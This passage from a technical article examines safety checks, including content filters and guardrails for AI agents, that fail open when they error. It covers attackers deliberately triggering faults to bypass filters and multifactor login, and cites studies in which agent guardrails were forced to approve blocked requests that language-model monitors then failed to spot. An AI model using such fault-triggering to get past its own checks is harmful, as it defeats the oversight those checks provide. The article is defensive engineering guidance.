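0.1% + 99.9% × 5% ≈ 5.1%

If the check failed closed, the share would be 5.0%. The difference looks too small to matter, so a team might reasonably decide to work on the 5% instead.

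An attacker who can cause the fault succeeds 100% of the time, since every message that triggers an error gets through. Improving the filter doesn't help, because even a perfect filter stops nothing while it is broken. A test with a random sample of harmful messages would still show 5.1%.

Deliberate faults also raise *p*, the chance that a failed request is harmful. If 1,000 of a million messages are harmful and errors strike 0.1% of messages at random, about 1,000 messages fail, and only one of them is harmful. If attackers learn to trigger the error every time, all 1,000 harmful messages fail, along with 999 legitimate ones, and *p* rises from 0.1% to 50%. The overall error rate only doubles, from 0.1% to 0.2%, which might not trigger an alert.

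With the company's figures for leaked secrets, allowing would then cost about $2,500 per failed message, while refusing would cost $1. The result for the rate limit does not change, because 50% is still below its break-even point of 98%.

A team should therefore ask who can make the check fail. An attacker could trigger many of the faults described so far with a null password, a malformed signature or a stray quotation mark. An attacker may also be able to send a message so long that the filter times out, or flood the server the check relies on. If the people the check is meant to stop can do any of these things, the average error rate doesn't predict how often the check will fail for them.

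### Attackers cut off a login check

FBI and CISA's *Russian State-Sponsored Cyber Actors Gain Network Access by Exploiting Default Multifactor Authentication* (March 2022) describes an attack of this kind. The attackers had got into a non-governmental organization's network through a neglected account with a weak password. To go further, they needed to log in as other people, but the organization required a second step after the password, and software on its computers had to confirm that step with an outside server.

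The attackers stopped the software from reaching the server. By default, the software let users in with only a password if the server was unreachable, so the second login step no longer protected active accounts. The attackers then accessed the organization's email and cloud storage.

This default is useful because, if the server or the internet connection goes down, administrators may need to log in to the machines that could fix it. The risk is small in ordinary outages, since an attacker would need to have a stolen password ready at the right moment. But these attackers did not have to wait for an outage, because they already had enough control of the network to cause one.

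The FBI and CISA note that any product of this type can fail open, and advise organizations to review their settings for it. If an organization changes the setting, a real outage would lock people out, so it also needs an emergency way in. Failing closed would not have fixed the weak password or the neglected account, but the second step exists for when a password has already failed.

### Browsers and revoked certificates

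Web browsers faced the same problem on a much larger scale. A secure website proves its identity with a certificate, which may be valid for a year or more. If someone steals the site's secret key, the company that issued the certificate can revoke it. For many years, browsers checked for revocation by querying the issuer's server whenever they received a certificate, usually through a system called OCSP.

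If a browser asked a certificate's issuer whether the certificate had been revoked and got no answer, it accepted the certificate anyway. Browser makers call this soft-fail, another name for failing open. ImperialViolet's *No, don't enable revocation checking* (2014), a post on the blog of Chrome engineer Adam Langley, gives the reasons. Connections to issuers' servers sometimes fail by chance. Hotel Wi-Fi networks often block them until the guest has logged in, and the login page may itself have a certificate that the browser needs to check. And if every browser required an answer, an attacker could take thousands of websites offline by flooding one issuer's server. Dark Reading's *Solving The SSL Certificate-Revocation Checking Shortfall* also reports a commercial worry that users would leave the first browser to reject certificates it couldn't check and switch to one that still accepted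 them.

These are strong arguments for availability, and all the main browsers accepted them, but soft-fail gave almost no protection. To use a stolen certificate, an attacker must intercept the victim's connection to the website. Someone who can do that, for example by running a fake Wi-Fi hotspot, can usually block the request to the issuer too. ImperialViolet's *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (2012) compares the check to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash" because it may work 99% of the time, but not when an attacker is present.

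The check also typically took about 300 milliseconds when it succeeded, and it revealed to the issuer which websites a person visited. Chrome's developers therefore planned to turn it off in most cases.

The same soft-fail check can be worthwhile elsewhere. When a computer verifies the signature on a program that arrived by email, the attacker may have no control over the victim's network, and would then need a second, harder attack to block the check. The value of a soft-fail check therefore depends on whether the attacker is already in a position to block it.

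Chrome replaced live revocation checks with a list of important revocations, which Google sends to every copy of Chrome. A copy that misses an update still checks certificates against its previous list. An attacker can block updates, but has to do so from the time the issuer revokes the certificate until the attack, whereas blocking a live check takes only a moment.

Chrome's list was always incomplete, because a full one seemed too large to send to everybody. Mozilla says it covers about 1% of revocations. Mozilla's *CRLite* (2025) describes how Firefox solved the size problem with a much more compact format. Since version 137, desktop Firefox has kept a list of all revoked certificates in the public certificate logs, about four million, and updated it every 12 hours. The downloads average 300 kilobytes a day.

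Live checks of whether a certificate has been revoked are now disappearing. *Ending OCSP Support in 2025* (Aas, 2024) set out a timetable for the certificate issuer Let's Encrypt to stop offering them. For over a decade, people argued about whether browsers should fail open or closed when a live check got no answer. The design that finally worked keeps revocation data on the user's computer, so the browser rarely has to make that choice.

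### Three checks, one database

Developers often put several checks in front of a risky action, so that if one fails open, the others still apply. This works less well if the checks fail at the same time.

Suppose an action has three checks and each is down 0.1% of the time (about 8.8 hours a year). If they fail independently, the chance that all three are down at once is 0.1% × 0.1% × 0.1%, or one in a billion. If all three rely on one database and fail only when it does, the chance is 0.1%, a million times higher.

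| Cause of the faults | All three fail open: time with no check | All three fail closed: time spent refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.03 seconds a year | 26 hours a year |
| Shared | 8.8 hours a year | 8.8 hours a year |

Independent checks are worst for availability when they all fail closed, because a fault in any of them blocks the action. If they fail open instead, random faults hardly matter, because the checks are rarely all down at once. This is a good argument for letting one layer fail open if the others are strong and independent. Layers that fail open offer much less protection against an attacker who can break each check in turn.

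Checks are rarely as independent as they look. If a tenth of each check's downtime came from a cause that all three share, the action would be unprotected for about 53 minutes a year instead of 0.03 seconds. In the email assistant, one overloaded database disabled both the rate limit and the permission test.

Many Cloudflare products read settings and login information from a data store called Workers KV, part of which relied on an outside cloud provider that ITPro identifies as Google. When that provider failed on 12 June 2025, the day of the Google outage, about 90% of requests to the store also failed. Hartman and Desai (2025), in *Cloudflare service outage June 12, 2025*, list more than 20 affected products and services.

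Customers had three ways to log in to Cloudflare's dashboard, and all three stopped working because they depended on Workers KV. Google login needed it directly, password login needed it through Turnstile, and login through an employer's system needed it through Access.

Cloudflare had designed Access and its web gateway to fail closed, and both did. Every login to Access that depended on a user's identity failed during the outage, which lasted nearly two and a half hours. A crash in Google's quota check therefore locked people out of applications at companies that may never have used Google Cloud. If Access and the gateway had failed open instead, the same fault would have removed both the login requirement and the traffic rules.

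Earlier that year, Cloudflare had moved the data store to a single outside provider to make it simpler to run. The company knew this increased the risk and saw it as a temporary step while it built its own storage, according to its *Redesigning Workers KV for increased availability and faster performance* (2025).

### Between allowing and refusing

The comparison assumes a program can only allow or refuse. Often it can do something in between, which lowers *D* without raising *H* much.

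When its content filter is down, the email assistant could hold messages in a queue and scan them once the filter recovers. If a short delay costs ten cents, compared with $2 for a refusal, holding an email is cheaper than sending it unscanned unless fewer than one in 50,000 emails contains a secret. The assistant must then report that the email is waiting, not sent. It should also release the queue gradually, because thousands of messages arriving at once could crash the filter again, much as Google's restarting servers overloaded their database. Holding doesn't work for a visitor waiting for a web page, or for a login code that expires in ten minutes.

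An agent that cannot check a command can ask its user to approve it. This suits rare and serious actions. If each decision takes 30 seconds, a hundred errors a day take 50 minutes, but 10,000 would take more than 80 hours. The request should say that the check failed, because a user who sees an ordinary approval prompt may assume that the command has already passed. The channel to the user can also break, as it did in gptme, and the program should usually refuse the command when that happens.

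When a check cannot run, a system can allow some actions rather than all of them. A server that loses access to its shared rate limit can apply a lower local one. A program that cannot look up permissions can let people read documents but not delete them, or let logged-in users continue but refuse new logins. During the June outage, Cloudflare switched off some of Turnstile's verification calls so that the fault would not block real people. Sites could then accept the same proof of humanity more than once, which an attacker might have exploited, but a bot still had to pass the test to get that proof.

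Some products let operators choose a response for each type of fault. *Exception Policies* documents the options in Suricata, an open-source program that inspects network traffic and can block attacks. When Suricata runs out of memory, encounters a protocol error, or joins a conversation that has already begun, it can let the traffic pass, drop it silently, or reject it with a notice to the sender. The operator chooses the response for each case. Some of these choices can apply to a single packet or to the whole conversation. Suricata does not offer the single-packet option when it joins a conversation late, because every later packet would require the same decision.

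All of these responses take preparation. In its guidance on building resilient systems, Google recommends deciding in advance which functions to switch off during a fault, telling users about any resulting risk, and disabling features that are no longer safe. The June outage had lasted 77 minutes before the engineers in charge of Cloudflare's gateway began changing its rules to work without the missing identity data.

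## How are such handlers found and replaced?

A team needs to know how a safety check fails now before it can choose how the check should fail. Reading every exception handler would take too long in most programs. *AIRA* reports an audit of six business systems that found 1,239 cases of suppressed exceptions in 1,643 files, and many of those handlers probably did not involve a safety check. Working backwards from the protected actions is quicker because there are far fewer of them.

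### Trace every path to the protected action

The email assistant has one protected action, `mail.send`. A text search finds the places that call it:

```sh
grep -rn "mail\.send(" --include="*.py" .
```

Suppose this finds the line in `send_email` and another in a forgotten script that sends reminders. For each one, the team works back to where the request enters the program, noting every check and what the program does if that check produces no result. The team should also note any code that decides whether a check is necessary, since that is where the flaws in Bambuddy and Craft CMS were.

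*Suspected Until Inspected* (Yang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) defines what to look for on each path. A check must come before the action, apply to the logged-in user and the object that the action touches, end the request if it fails, and be strong enough for that action. Permission to read a file, for example, does not justify deleting it.

The tool FLINT applies this definition to web applications in five programming languages. An AI model lists each place where the application reads or changes stored data, along with the checks that seem to protect it. A second program, which uses no AI, then reads the code to work out where each value comes from and whether the check covers every path. The model can mark any place as needing protection, but only the second program can clear it.

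FLINT found 112 previously unknown, exploitable flaws. One was in a business-intelligence platform that checked whether a user was allowed to delete an access token. The code used the user's own identity in the token description it passed to the check, so the check always succeeded, and any logged-in user who knew the identifier of someone else's token could delete it. The AI model alone missed this flaw. On 69 pairs of vulnerable and corrected code, FLINT caught 85% of the vulnerable versions, compared with 47% for the model alone.

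FLINT looks for missing and mistaken checks in general, not just faulty handlers. But someone tracing paths by hand can apply the same rule, treating a path as unprotected until they can show from the code that it is protected.

### Search for permissive handlers

After fixing gptme, Bob advised other developers to search their permission code for `except.*return True`. That pattern matches only if both parts are on the same line, and in gptme's own faulty handlers `return True` was two lines below `except`. This search also looks at the five lines after each `except`:

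```sh
grep -rn -A 5 "except" --include="*.py" . | grep -E "return (True|\[\])"
```

In the email assistant, it finds the handlers in `within_limit` and `find_problems`. It misses the two in `send_email`, which log the error and carry on without returning anything.

A more reliable search uses the program's syntax tree, a structured form of the code that shows which lines belong to which handler. Python can build one itself:

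```python
import ast, sys

PERMISSIVE = {"return", "return True", "return None", "return []", "return {}"}

for path in sys.argv[1:]:
    with open(path) as file:
        tree = ast.parse(file.read())
    for node in ast.walk(tree):
        if isinstance(node, ast.ExceptHandler):
            last = node.body[-1]
            if ast.unparse(last) in PERMISSIVE:
                print(path, node.lineno, "returns a permissive value")
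            elif not isinstance(last, (ast.Return, ast.Raise)):
                print(path, node.lineno, "lets the program continue")
```

The script examines the last statement of every handler. It reports handlers that end by returning a value that often means "yes" or "nothing found", and handlers that end without returning or raising anything. It finds all four handlers in the email assistant.

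The search will also report many harmless handlers and miss some dangerous ones. For example, in a function called `is_blocked`, the permissive answer is `False`, which is not on the list. Faults that involve no handler, such as a `return` inside `finally` or a `get` that defaults to an empty list, need separate searches.

The script also cannot follow a value from one function to another. It reports that `find_problems` returns an empty list, but not that `send_email` treats an empty list as a clean email. *AIRA*'s scanner is also weaker across files than within a single file. So someone has to read the callers of each suspicious function, starting with the functions on the paths to a protected action.

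Teams that use several languages can write similar rules for Semgrep, which searches code for patterns. Trail of Bits' *Advanced usage* explains that three dots in a Semgrep pattern stand for any number of arguments or statements.

### What existing linters flag

Linters scan code for suspicious patterns without running it. Several have rules about exception handlers, but most of these rules are designed to preserve information about errors and do not check whether the program goes on to do something risky.

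| Rule | What it flags | Handlers flagged in the email assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Ruff BLE001 | Broad handlers, unless they raise the exception again or log its full details | 4 of 4 |
| Ruff S110 and Bandit B110 | Handlers that contain only `pass`, Python's "do nothing" | 0 of 4 |
| CodeQL `py/empty-except` | Empty handlers | 0 of 4 |
| Sourcery `do-not-use-bare-except` | `except:` with no exception named | 0 of 4 |

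Ruff's BLE001 does best, but it is easy to satisfy without fixing anything. According to Astral's *blind-except (BLE001)*, the rule ignores a handler that calls `logging.exception()`. A later change, Ruff's *Allow more logging methods (BLE001)*, extended the exemption to every logging level, including debug, provided the call records the exception's details. This code therefore passes all the rules in the table:

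```python
try:
    check_permission(user, recipient)
except Exception:
    logging.exception("permission check")
mail.send(recipient, text)
```

A programmer could write this code by following a linter's advice. Astral's *try-except-pass (S110)* suggests logging the exception when a handler contains only `pass`. The operator then has a record of the failure, but the email still goes out. Sourcery's *Do Not Use Bare Except* replaces `except:` with `except Exception:`, which is still a broad handler.

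Bandit, a security linter for Python, accepts a handler that assigns a value. Debian's copy of its test file *try_except_pass.py* labels a bare `except` that sets `a = 2` as "good". A handler that sets `allowed = True` has the same form.

GitHub's *Empty except*, the page for the CodeQL rule, has an example much closer to a failed safety check. A program tries to give up its special privileges, fails, ignores the exception and keeps running with them. shoulder.dev's *Security Check Failing Open* describes a rule that looks for login, permission and validation checks whose handlers return success. The page gives no figures on how many such handlers the rule catches.

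Turning on a rule can leave the old handlers in place. Keystone's *Enable try_except_pass Bandit test* records that the developers of OpenStack's identity service marked the existing cases `nosec` when they adopted Bandit's test. This marker tells Bandit to ignore those cases, so the test stops new ones from being added without producing a warning for every old one. A team that does the same should keep a list of the exemptions and review the ones near protected actions.

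General security scanners may not help much either. In *Unsafe Code Detection Benchmark*, Konstantinov and Iarlykanova (2025) wrote 33 realistic examples of flawed checks in Python, such as a program that checks permission for one item and then acts on another. The scanners' built-in rules found none of them. Konstantinov and Iarlykanova advise teams to write rules for their own code and to simplify any code they can't write a rule for.

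For the email assistant, a simple rule would be to let only one function call `mail.send`. A text search can enforce that rule, but no search can reliably determine whether every handler in the program is safe.

### Make each check fail on purpose

Fault injection shows what a handler really does. The tests should break the services that the checks depend on and leave the checks themselves in place. This table lists five faults for each check in the email assistant:

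| Fault | Rate limit (`db.get_usage`) | Permission test (`db.get_rules`) | Content filter (`requests.post`) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout | Raises `TimeoutError` | Raises `TimeoutError` | Raises `requests.Timeout` |
| Malformed reply | Returns the text "error" | Returns the text "error" | Returns a web page |
| Missing field | Leaves out `sent_today` | Leaves out `may_email` | Leaves out `problems` |
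| Empty result | Returns `None` | Returns an empty list of recipients | Returns nothing, with status 200 |
| Process crash | Raises `ConnectionError` | Raises `ConnectionError` | Raises `requests.ConnectionError` |

In each of the 15 tests, the user is under the limit, the recipient is normally on the approved list, and the text is harmless. Only the fault gives the program a reason to stop. The assertion is always that `mail.send` did not run. Here are the tests for the content filter:

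```python
def reply(status, body):
    r = requests.Response()
    r.status_code, r._content = status, body
    return r

FAULTS = [
    {"side_effect": requests.Timeout},
    {"return_value": reply(502, b"<h1>502 Bad Gateway</h1>")},
    {"return_value": reply(200, b'{"findings": ["password"]}')},
    {"return_value": reply(200, b"")},
    {"side_effect": requests.ConnectionError},
]

@pytest.mark.parametrize("fault", FAULTS)
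def test_filter_fault_stops_email(fault):
    with patch("assistant.requests.post", **fault), \
         patch("assistant.mail.send") as send:
        try:
            send_email("ana", "bo@example.com", "Hello")
        except Exception:
            pass     # crashing is acceptable here, sending is not
        send.assert_not_called()
```

A stand-in for the database (not shown) supplies Ana's count and approved list. The original program fails all 15 tests because it sends the email every time.

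A program that never sends anything would pass all of these tests, so the team also needs a test in which every service works and `mail.send` runs exactly once. Without it, a mistake in the tests' set-up could make the program look safe.

Some faults raise no exception and are easy to forget. The testing tool *AgentCheck* (2026) includes a "silent empty" reply among its twelve faults for AI agents, and an agent passes only if it treats the reply as missing information, not as a negative result. *Guardrails as Scapegoats* (2026) describes an experiment that used only such faults. Every reply had status 200 and valid syntax but was empty or incomplete.

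The expected result should be equally specific. *PolicyGuard* (2026) describes a filter that stops coding agents from leaking confidential data. The paper requires the filter to block the prompt after a timeout, an unreadable reply, a service error or an unknown verdict. A team can turn such a list directly into tests.

Larger programs have too many handlers for anyone to write every test by hand. *Reasoning and Improving on Software Resilience against Unanticipated Exceptions* (2014) describes a way to raise exceptions automatically inside `try` blocks while the existing tests run. The method also identifies the blocks that the tests cannot assess, so the team knows where to add tests.

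AI models can suggest further faults. *Beyond Fixed Fault Models* (2026) compared faults written by a language model with faults generated from fixed rules in OpenStack, a large cloud-computing system. The model's faults produced a wider range of failures, but the fixed rules gave more control and more repeatable results. A team might therefore keep a fixed table for routine tests and occasionally use a model to look for gaps in the table.

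Stand-ins can also behave differently from real services. Bob recommends shutting down the permission server while an agent is running to see whether the agent stops. A guard script for a coding agent needs a similar test, with its failure setting in place.

### Compare actions with completed checks

Tests cover only the faults that somebody thought of, so the team also needs to watch the running system. A useful comparison is between the number of protected actions and the number of checks that finished and allowed them. Suppose the email assistant receives 10,300 requests in a day and sends 10,040 emails:

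| Check | Allowed | Refused | Failed | Emails sent without its approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate limit | 10,200 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Permission test | 10,050 | 150 | 0 | 0 |
| Content filter | 9,940 | 10 | 100 | 100 |

The content filter failed 100 times, and the assistant sent all 100 of those emails. The team can see this only because it counts filter failures separately. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), a paper on measuring the reliability of AI agents, also separates such cases, using a third verdict, "unevaluated". Counting them as compliant would overstate a system's reliability, and counting them as violations would understate it.

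Daily totals can still miss emails that bypass the rate limit. The limit approved 160 requests that later checks refused, so up to 160 emails could bypass it before the number sent exceeded the number approved. It is better to give each request an identifier and look for emails with no matching approval.

The figures should come from the mail server and the filter's server, not from the assistant. When `find_problems` turns an error into an empty list, the assistant would record the email as approved, but the filter's records would show no verdict for it. If somebody had renamed the `problems` field, the filter's records would show that it found a password in an email the assistant then sent.

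Operators should also count how often each handler runs. OpenStack's *B110*, Bandit's page on empty handlers, notes that an unusually large number of errors can mean that someone is trying to disrupt a service. If checks normally fail on 0.1% of 10,000 emails a day, that is ten failures a day, or 0.07 in an average ten minutes. Reasonable alerts might be:

- five timeouts within ten minutes, which suggests an outage
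- a single `KeyError` or `TypeError`, which suggests a bug that will last until somebody fixes it
- three failures for one user within an hour, in case that user is causing them
- no report from the counter for five minutes, because a broken counter can look like a day without errors

### Send requests that the program must refuse

Records may not reveal a check that wrongly reports success. In *When Agentic Executions Fail*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) injected ten types of fault into five AI agent systems. In 25 runs, they made a guardrail pass a request it should have blocked. They then gave records of the runs to five language models and asked what had gone wrong.

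No model included the bypassed guardrail among its top three guesses in more than one of the 25 runs. The models usually found no fault, because a forged approval looks the same as a real one to anyone who does not know the right answer. Giving them a record of a normal run for comparison did not help. Specialised tools might do better than these general-purpose models, but they would also need some way to determine the right answer.

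The team knows the correct answer to a test request in advance. Every five minutes, the email assistant's operators could send three emails from test accounts. One account has reached its daily limit, another writes to an address not on its approved list, and the third sends a made-up password. All the addresses belong to the company, so an email that gets through does no harm. Each email must break only one rule, because otherwise one working check could hide the failure of another.

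The operators should also check the reason for each refusal. If the program refuses the invented password because the filter is down, the filter has failed closed, but the test has not shown that it can find passwords. The operators can detect a program that refuses everything by sending a fourth, harmless email, which should arrive.

One test every five minutes makes 288 a day. If a check fails open on every request, the next test reveals it. If it fails open on a random 1% of requests, the tests have a 94% chance of catching it within a day, but at 0.1% the chance is only 25%. The tests are unlikely to catch a fault that occurs only when an attacker sends an unusual message, so it helps to vary the length and format of the test emails.

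### A `send_email` that needs an approval

This version of the email assistant can call `mail.send` only with an object that the checks produce:

```python
class Refused(Exception):
    pass

@dataclass(frozen=True)
class ApprovedEmail:
    recipient: str
    text: str

def field(record, name, kind):
    value = record[name]
    if not isinstance(value, kind):
        raise TypeError(name)
    return value

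def approve(user, recipient, text):
    if field(db.get_usage(user), "sent_today", int) >= 50:
        raise Refused("daily limit")
    if recipient not in field(db.get_rules(user), "may_email", list):
        raise Refused("recipient")
    reply = requests.post(FILTER_URL, json={"text": text}, timeout=5)
    reply.raise_for_status()
    if field(reply.json(), "problems", list):
        raise Refused("content")
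    return ApprovedEmail(recipient, text)

def deliver(email):
    if not isinstance(email, ApprovedEmail):
        raise TypeError("not an approved email")
    mail.send(email.recipient, email.text)

def send_email(user, recipient, text):
    try:
        email = approve(user, recipient, text)
    except Refused as refusal:
        return f"refused: {refusal}"
    except (TimeoutError, ConnectionError, requests.RequestException) as error:
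        log.warning("check unavailable: %s", error)
        return "not sent: check unavailable, try again later"
    except Exception:
        log.exception("check failed")
        return "not sent: check failed"
    deliver(email)
    return "sent"
```

`approve` contains no handlers, so any exception ends it before it can create an `ApprovedEmail`. The function `field` raises an exception if a field is missing or holds the wrong type of value. The type check matters for the approved list because, if the database returned the addresses as a single string, a recipient would pass Python's check if their address appeared anywhere in that string. For example, `o@example.com` would match `bo@example.com`.

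All the error handling is in `send_email`. The program handles a refusal first, then the errors the programmer expects during an outage, then everything else. The last handler is as broad as those in the original program, but it refuses to send the email. If someone deleted its `return` line, the program would continue to `deliver(email)`, where Python would raise an exception because `email` has no value. The same mistake in the original program sent the email.

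The corrected login function in the University of Wisconsin chapter is less robust. Its handler now sets `loggedIn` to false, but the variable still starts as true, which the chapter calls bad practice. A later example works more like `approve`. In it, a separate function raises an exception if the password is wrong, and the program reaches `return true` only if that function finishes normally. The chapter recommends logging a fatal error and stopping the program for an exception that a programmer believes cannot occur.

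`ApprovedEmail` also carries the exact recipient and text that passed the checks. In the new program, `deliver` takes its values from this object, so a programmer cannot easily send a different text by mistake. Konstantinov and Iarlykanova give an example of a program that checks one value and uses another. A restaurant's website checks the tip in the web address, which is 20, but charges the customer using the tip in the body of the request, which is −50. The tip of 20 passes the check, and the customer gets $50.

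Python lets a programmer create an `ApprovedEmail` without running the checks. To find code that bypasses them, the team can search for `ApprovedEmail(` outside `approve` and for `mail.send(` outside `deliver`. In Java, a private constructor would let the compiler enforce much the same rule.

Some systems for controlling AI agents use similar designs. In *Faramesh* (2026), an agent's action needs an explicit permit, so the action is refused if the component that issues permits crashes or times out. *The Last Human Gate* (2026), a paper on automating approvals in organizations, recommends specifying what happens after a timeout or a malformed record, and warns against letting the final step fill in a default approval. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) recommends extra checks in front of tools that carry out any well-formed request. A tool that enforces the rules itself responds to a request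 that breaks them by raising an error and changing nothing, as `deliver` does with an unapproved email.

### The four faults again

The new program passes all 15 tests. It also stops all four of the emails that the original program let Ana send:

| Fault | Where `approve` stops | What Ana sees | Log entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database timeout | Rate limit | "not sent: check unavailable, try again later" | Warning |
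| Renamed field | Rate limit | "not sent: check failed" | Error with full details |
| Error page from the filter | Content filter | "not sent: check unavailable, try again later" | Warning |
| Real denial | Permission test | "refused: recipient" | None |

The JSON error message would have got past the original program even without its handlers. Now `raise_for_status` raises an exception if the message arrives with an error status, and `field` raises one if the status is 200.

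Ana can now tell a refusal from a fault, and an operator can tell an outage from a bug. But the renamed field stops all company email until somebody fixes the code, which may be too severe for a limit meant mainly to prevent a little extra load.

### Make a decision to fail open visible

By the earlier comparison of costs, the company would do better to let the rate limit fail open. It can do so for outages without doing so for bugs, by moving the limit into its own function, which `approve` then calls:

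```python
MAX_OPEN = 600         # seconds; agreed by the mail team, review in June
outage_began = None

def check_limit(user):
    global outage_began
    try:
        sent = field(db.get_usage(user), "sent_today", int)
    except (TimeoutError, ConnectionError) as error:
        now = time.monotonic()
        if outage_began is None:
            outage_began = now
        if now - outage_began > MAX_OPEN:
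            raise
        log.warning("FAIL OPEN, daily limit skipped: %s: %s", user, error)
        return
    outage_began = None
    if sent >= 50:
        raise Refused("daily limit")
```

If the database is unreachable, the function skips the limit for up to ten minutes and then raises the exception, so `send_email` refuses. A `KeyError` from a renamed field still blocks the email at once. Every skipped check leaves a log entry that operators can count. The comment at the top records who made the decision and when to review it, so a reviewer can see that the handler fails open on purpose.

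One successful query resets the clock on the time limit, so a database that fails half the time could cause half the checks to be skipped all day. An alert on the number of "FAIL OPEN" entries would catch this. The function also makes little difference while the permission test uses the same database, because an outage would still block the email at that test. To benefit from the function, the company would have to keep a recent copy of the approved list, as described earlier, or move the counts to another database.

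In *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a robot controlled by a language model rejects any ordinary action if the safety check crashes or a field is missing. But a robot that could do nothing at all might be dangerous, so a separate policy authorizes a few emergency actions in advance, such as stopping, releasing a dangerous grip or calling for help. The paper also warns against a controller that carries out the model's original command because the safety check has crashed.

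People sometimes need to override a working check too. Cloudflare's AI reviewers can block changes to its code, but an engineer can force an approval by writing "break glass" in a comment, according to *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026). The system records each override, and engineers used 288 in the first month, on 0.6% of proposed changes. An override that people must request and the system records is much easier to supervise than a handler that grants approval automatically.

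### Cloudflare's rule book

After its outages in 2025, Cloudflare wrote its engineering standards into a rule book called the Codex. One rule bans `.unwrap()` outside tests and build scripts. In Rust, `.unwrap()` gets the value an operation produced and crashes the program if the operation failed, as happened in Cloudflare's bot-detection module in November 2025. Another rule requires services to check that the systems they depend on are in an expected state.

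At Cloudflare, specialists propose engineering rules and their colleagues comment on them. In *How Cloudflare enforces engineering standards using AI*, Reimann explains that the AI reviewer starts reporting violations once a set of rules is approved. It withholds approval of a change only if the change violates a requirement marked "MUST" and Cloudflare has separately declared the set enforced. This gives teams time to adapt. Cloudflare also turns rules that a program can check into linter rules, which give an answer in milliseconds. An AI review takes a few minutes, and engineers had complained about the delay.

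According to InfoQ (2026), the reviewer reported almost 230,000 violations between the start of 2026 and August, and withheld approval for nearly 16,000 of them, or about 7%. These figures show that a large company can apply written rules to many changes, but not how many of the reports were correct or how many concerned error handling. Reimann gives no figures on whether the company has had fewer incidents.

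Cloudflare claims that its reviewers would have rejected the code behind the November and December outages if it had enforced the rules earlier. This is plausible for November's `.unwrap()`, which is easy to spot. But the December outage came from an old bug, which a review of new changes would have caught only if the rules had existed when somebody wrote or edited that code.

Both outages also came from code that failed closed by crashing. A ban on `.unwrap()` makes the programmer handle the error but does not specify whether the handler should allow or refuse. A programmer in a hurry could comply by returning a permissive value. Safety checks therefore also need a rule that an error leads to refusal unless someone has approved an exception to that rule.

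Cloudflare's reviewers might still miss a handler that fails open. The security reviewer is instructed to look for ways around login and permission checks but to ignore theoretical risks that depend on unlikely conditions, and it could treat a database failure at the wrong moment as one of those risks. The system also leans towards approval, so a single warning does not block a change. Cloudflare acknowledges that the reviewers struggle with effects on other systems, and the code that calls a faulty check may be in one of those systems.

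Other companies can now try something similar without building their own system. *Custom Code Review rules for Codex* (Srikanth, 2026) describes how teams can add rules for OpenAI's code reviewer to `AGENTS.md`, a file of instructions for AI agents. A team could write: "If a safety check raises an exception, the protected action must not run. Any exemption from this rule needs a named owner, a time limit and a log entry." The reviewer would apply the rule to new changes, but the team would still have to search its existing code for handlers that break it.
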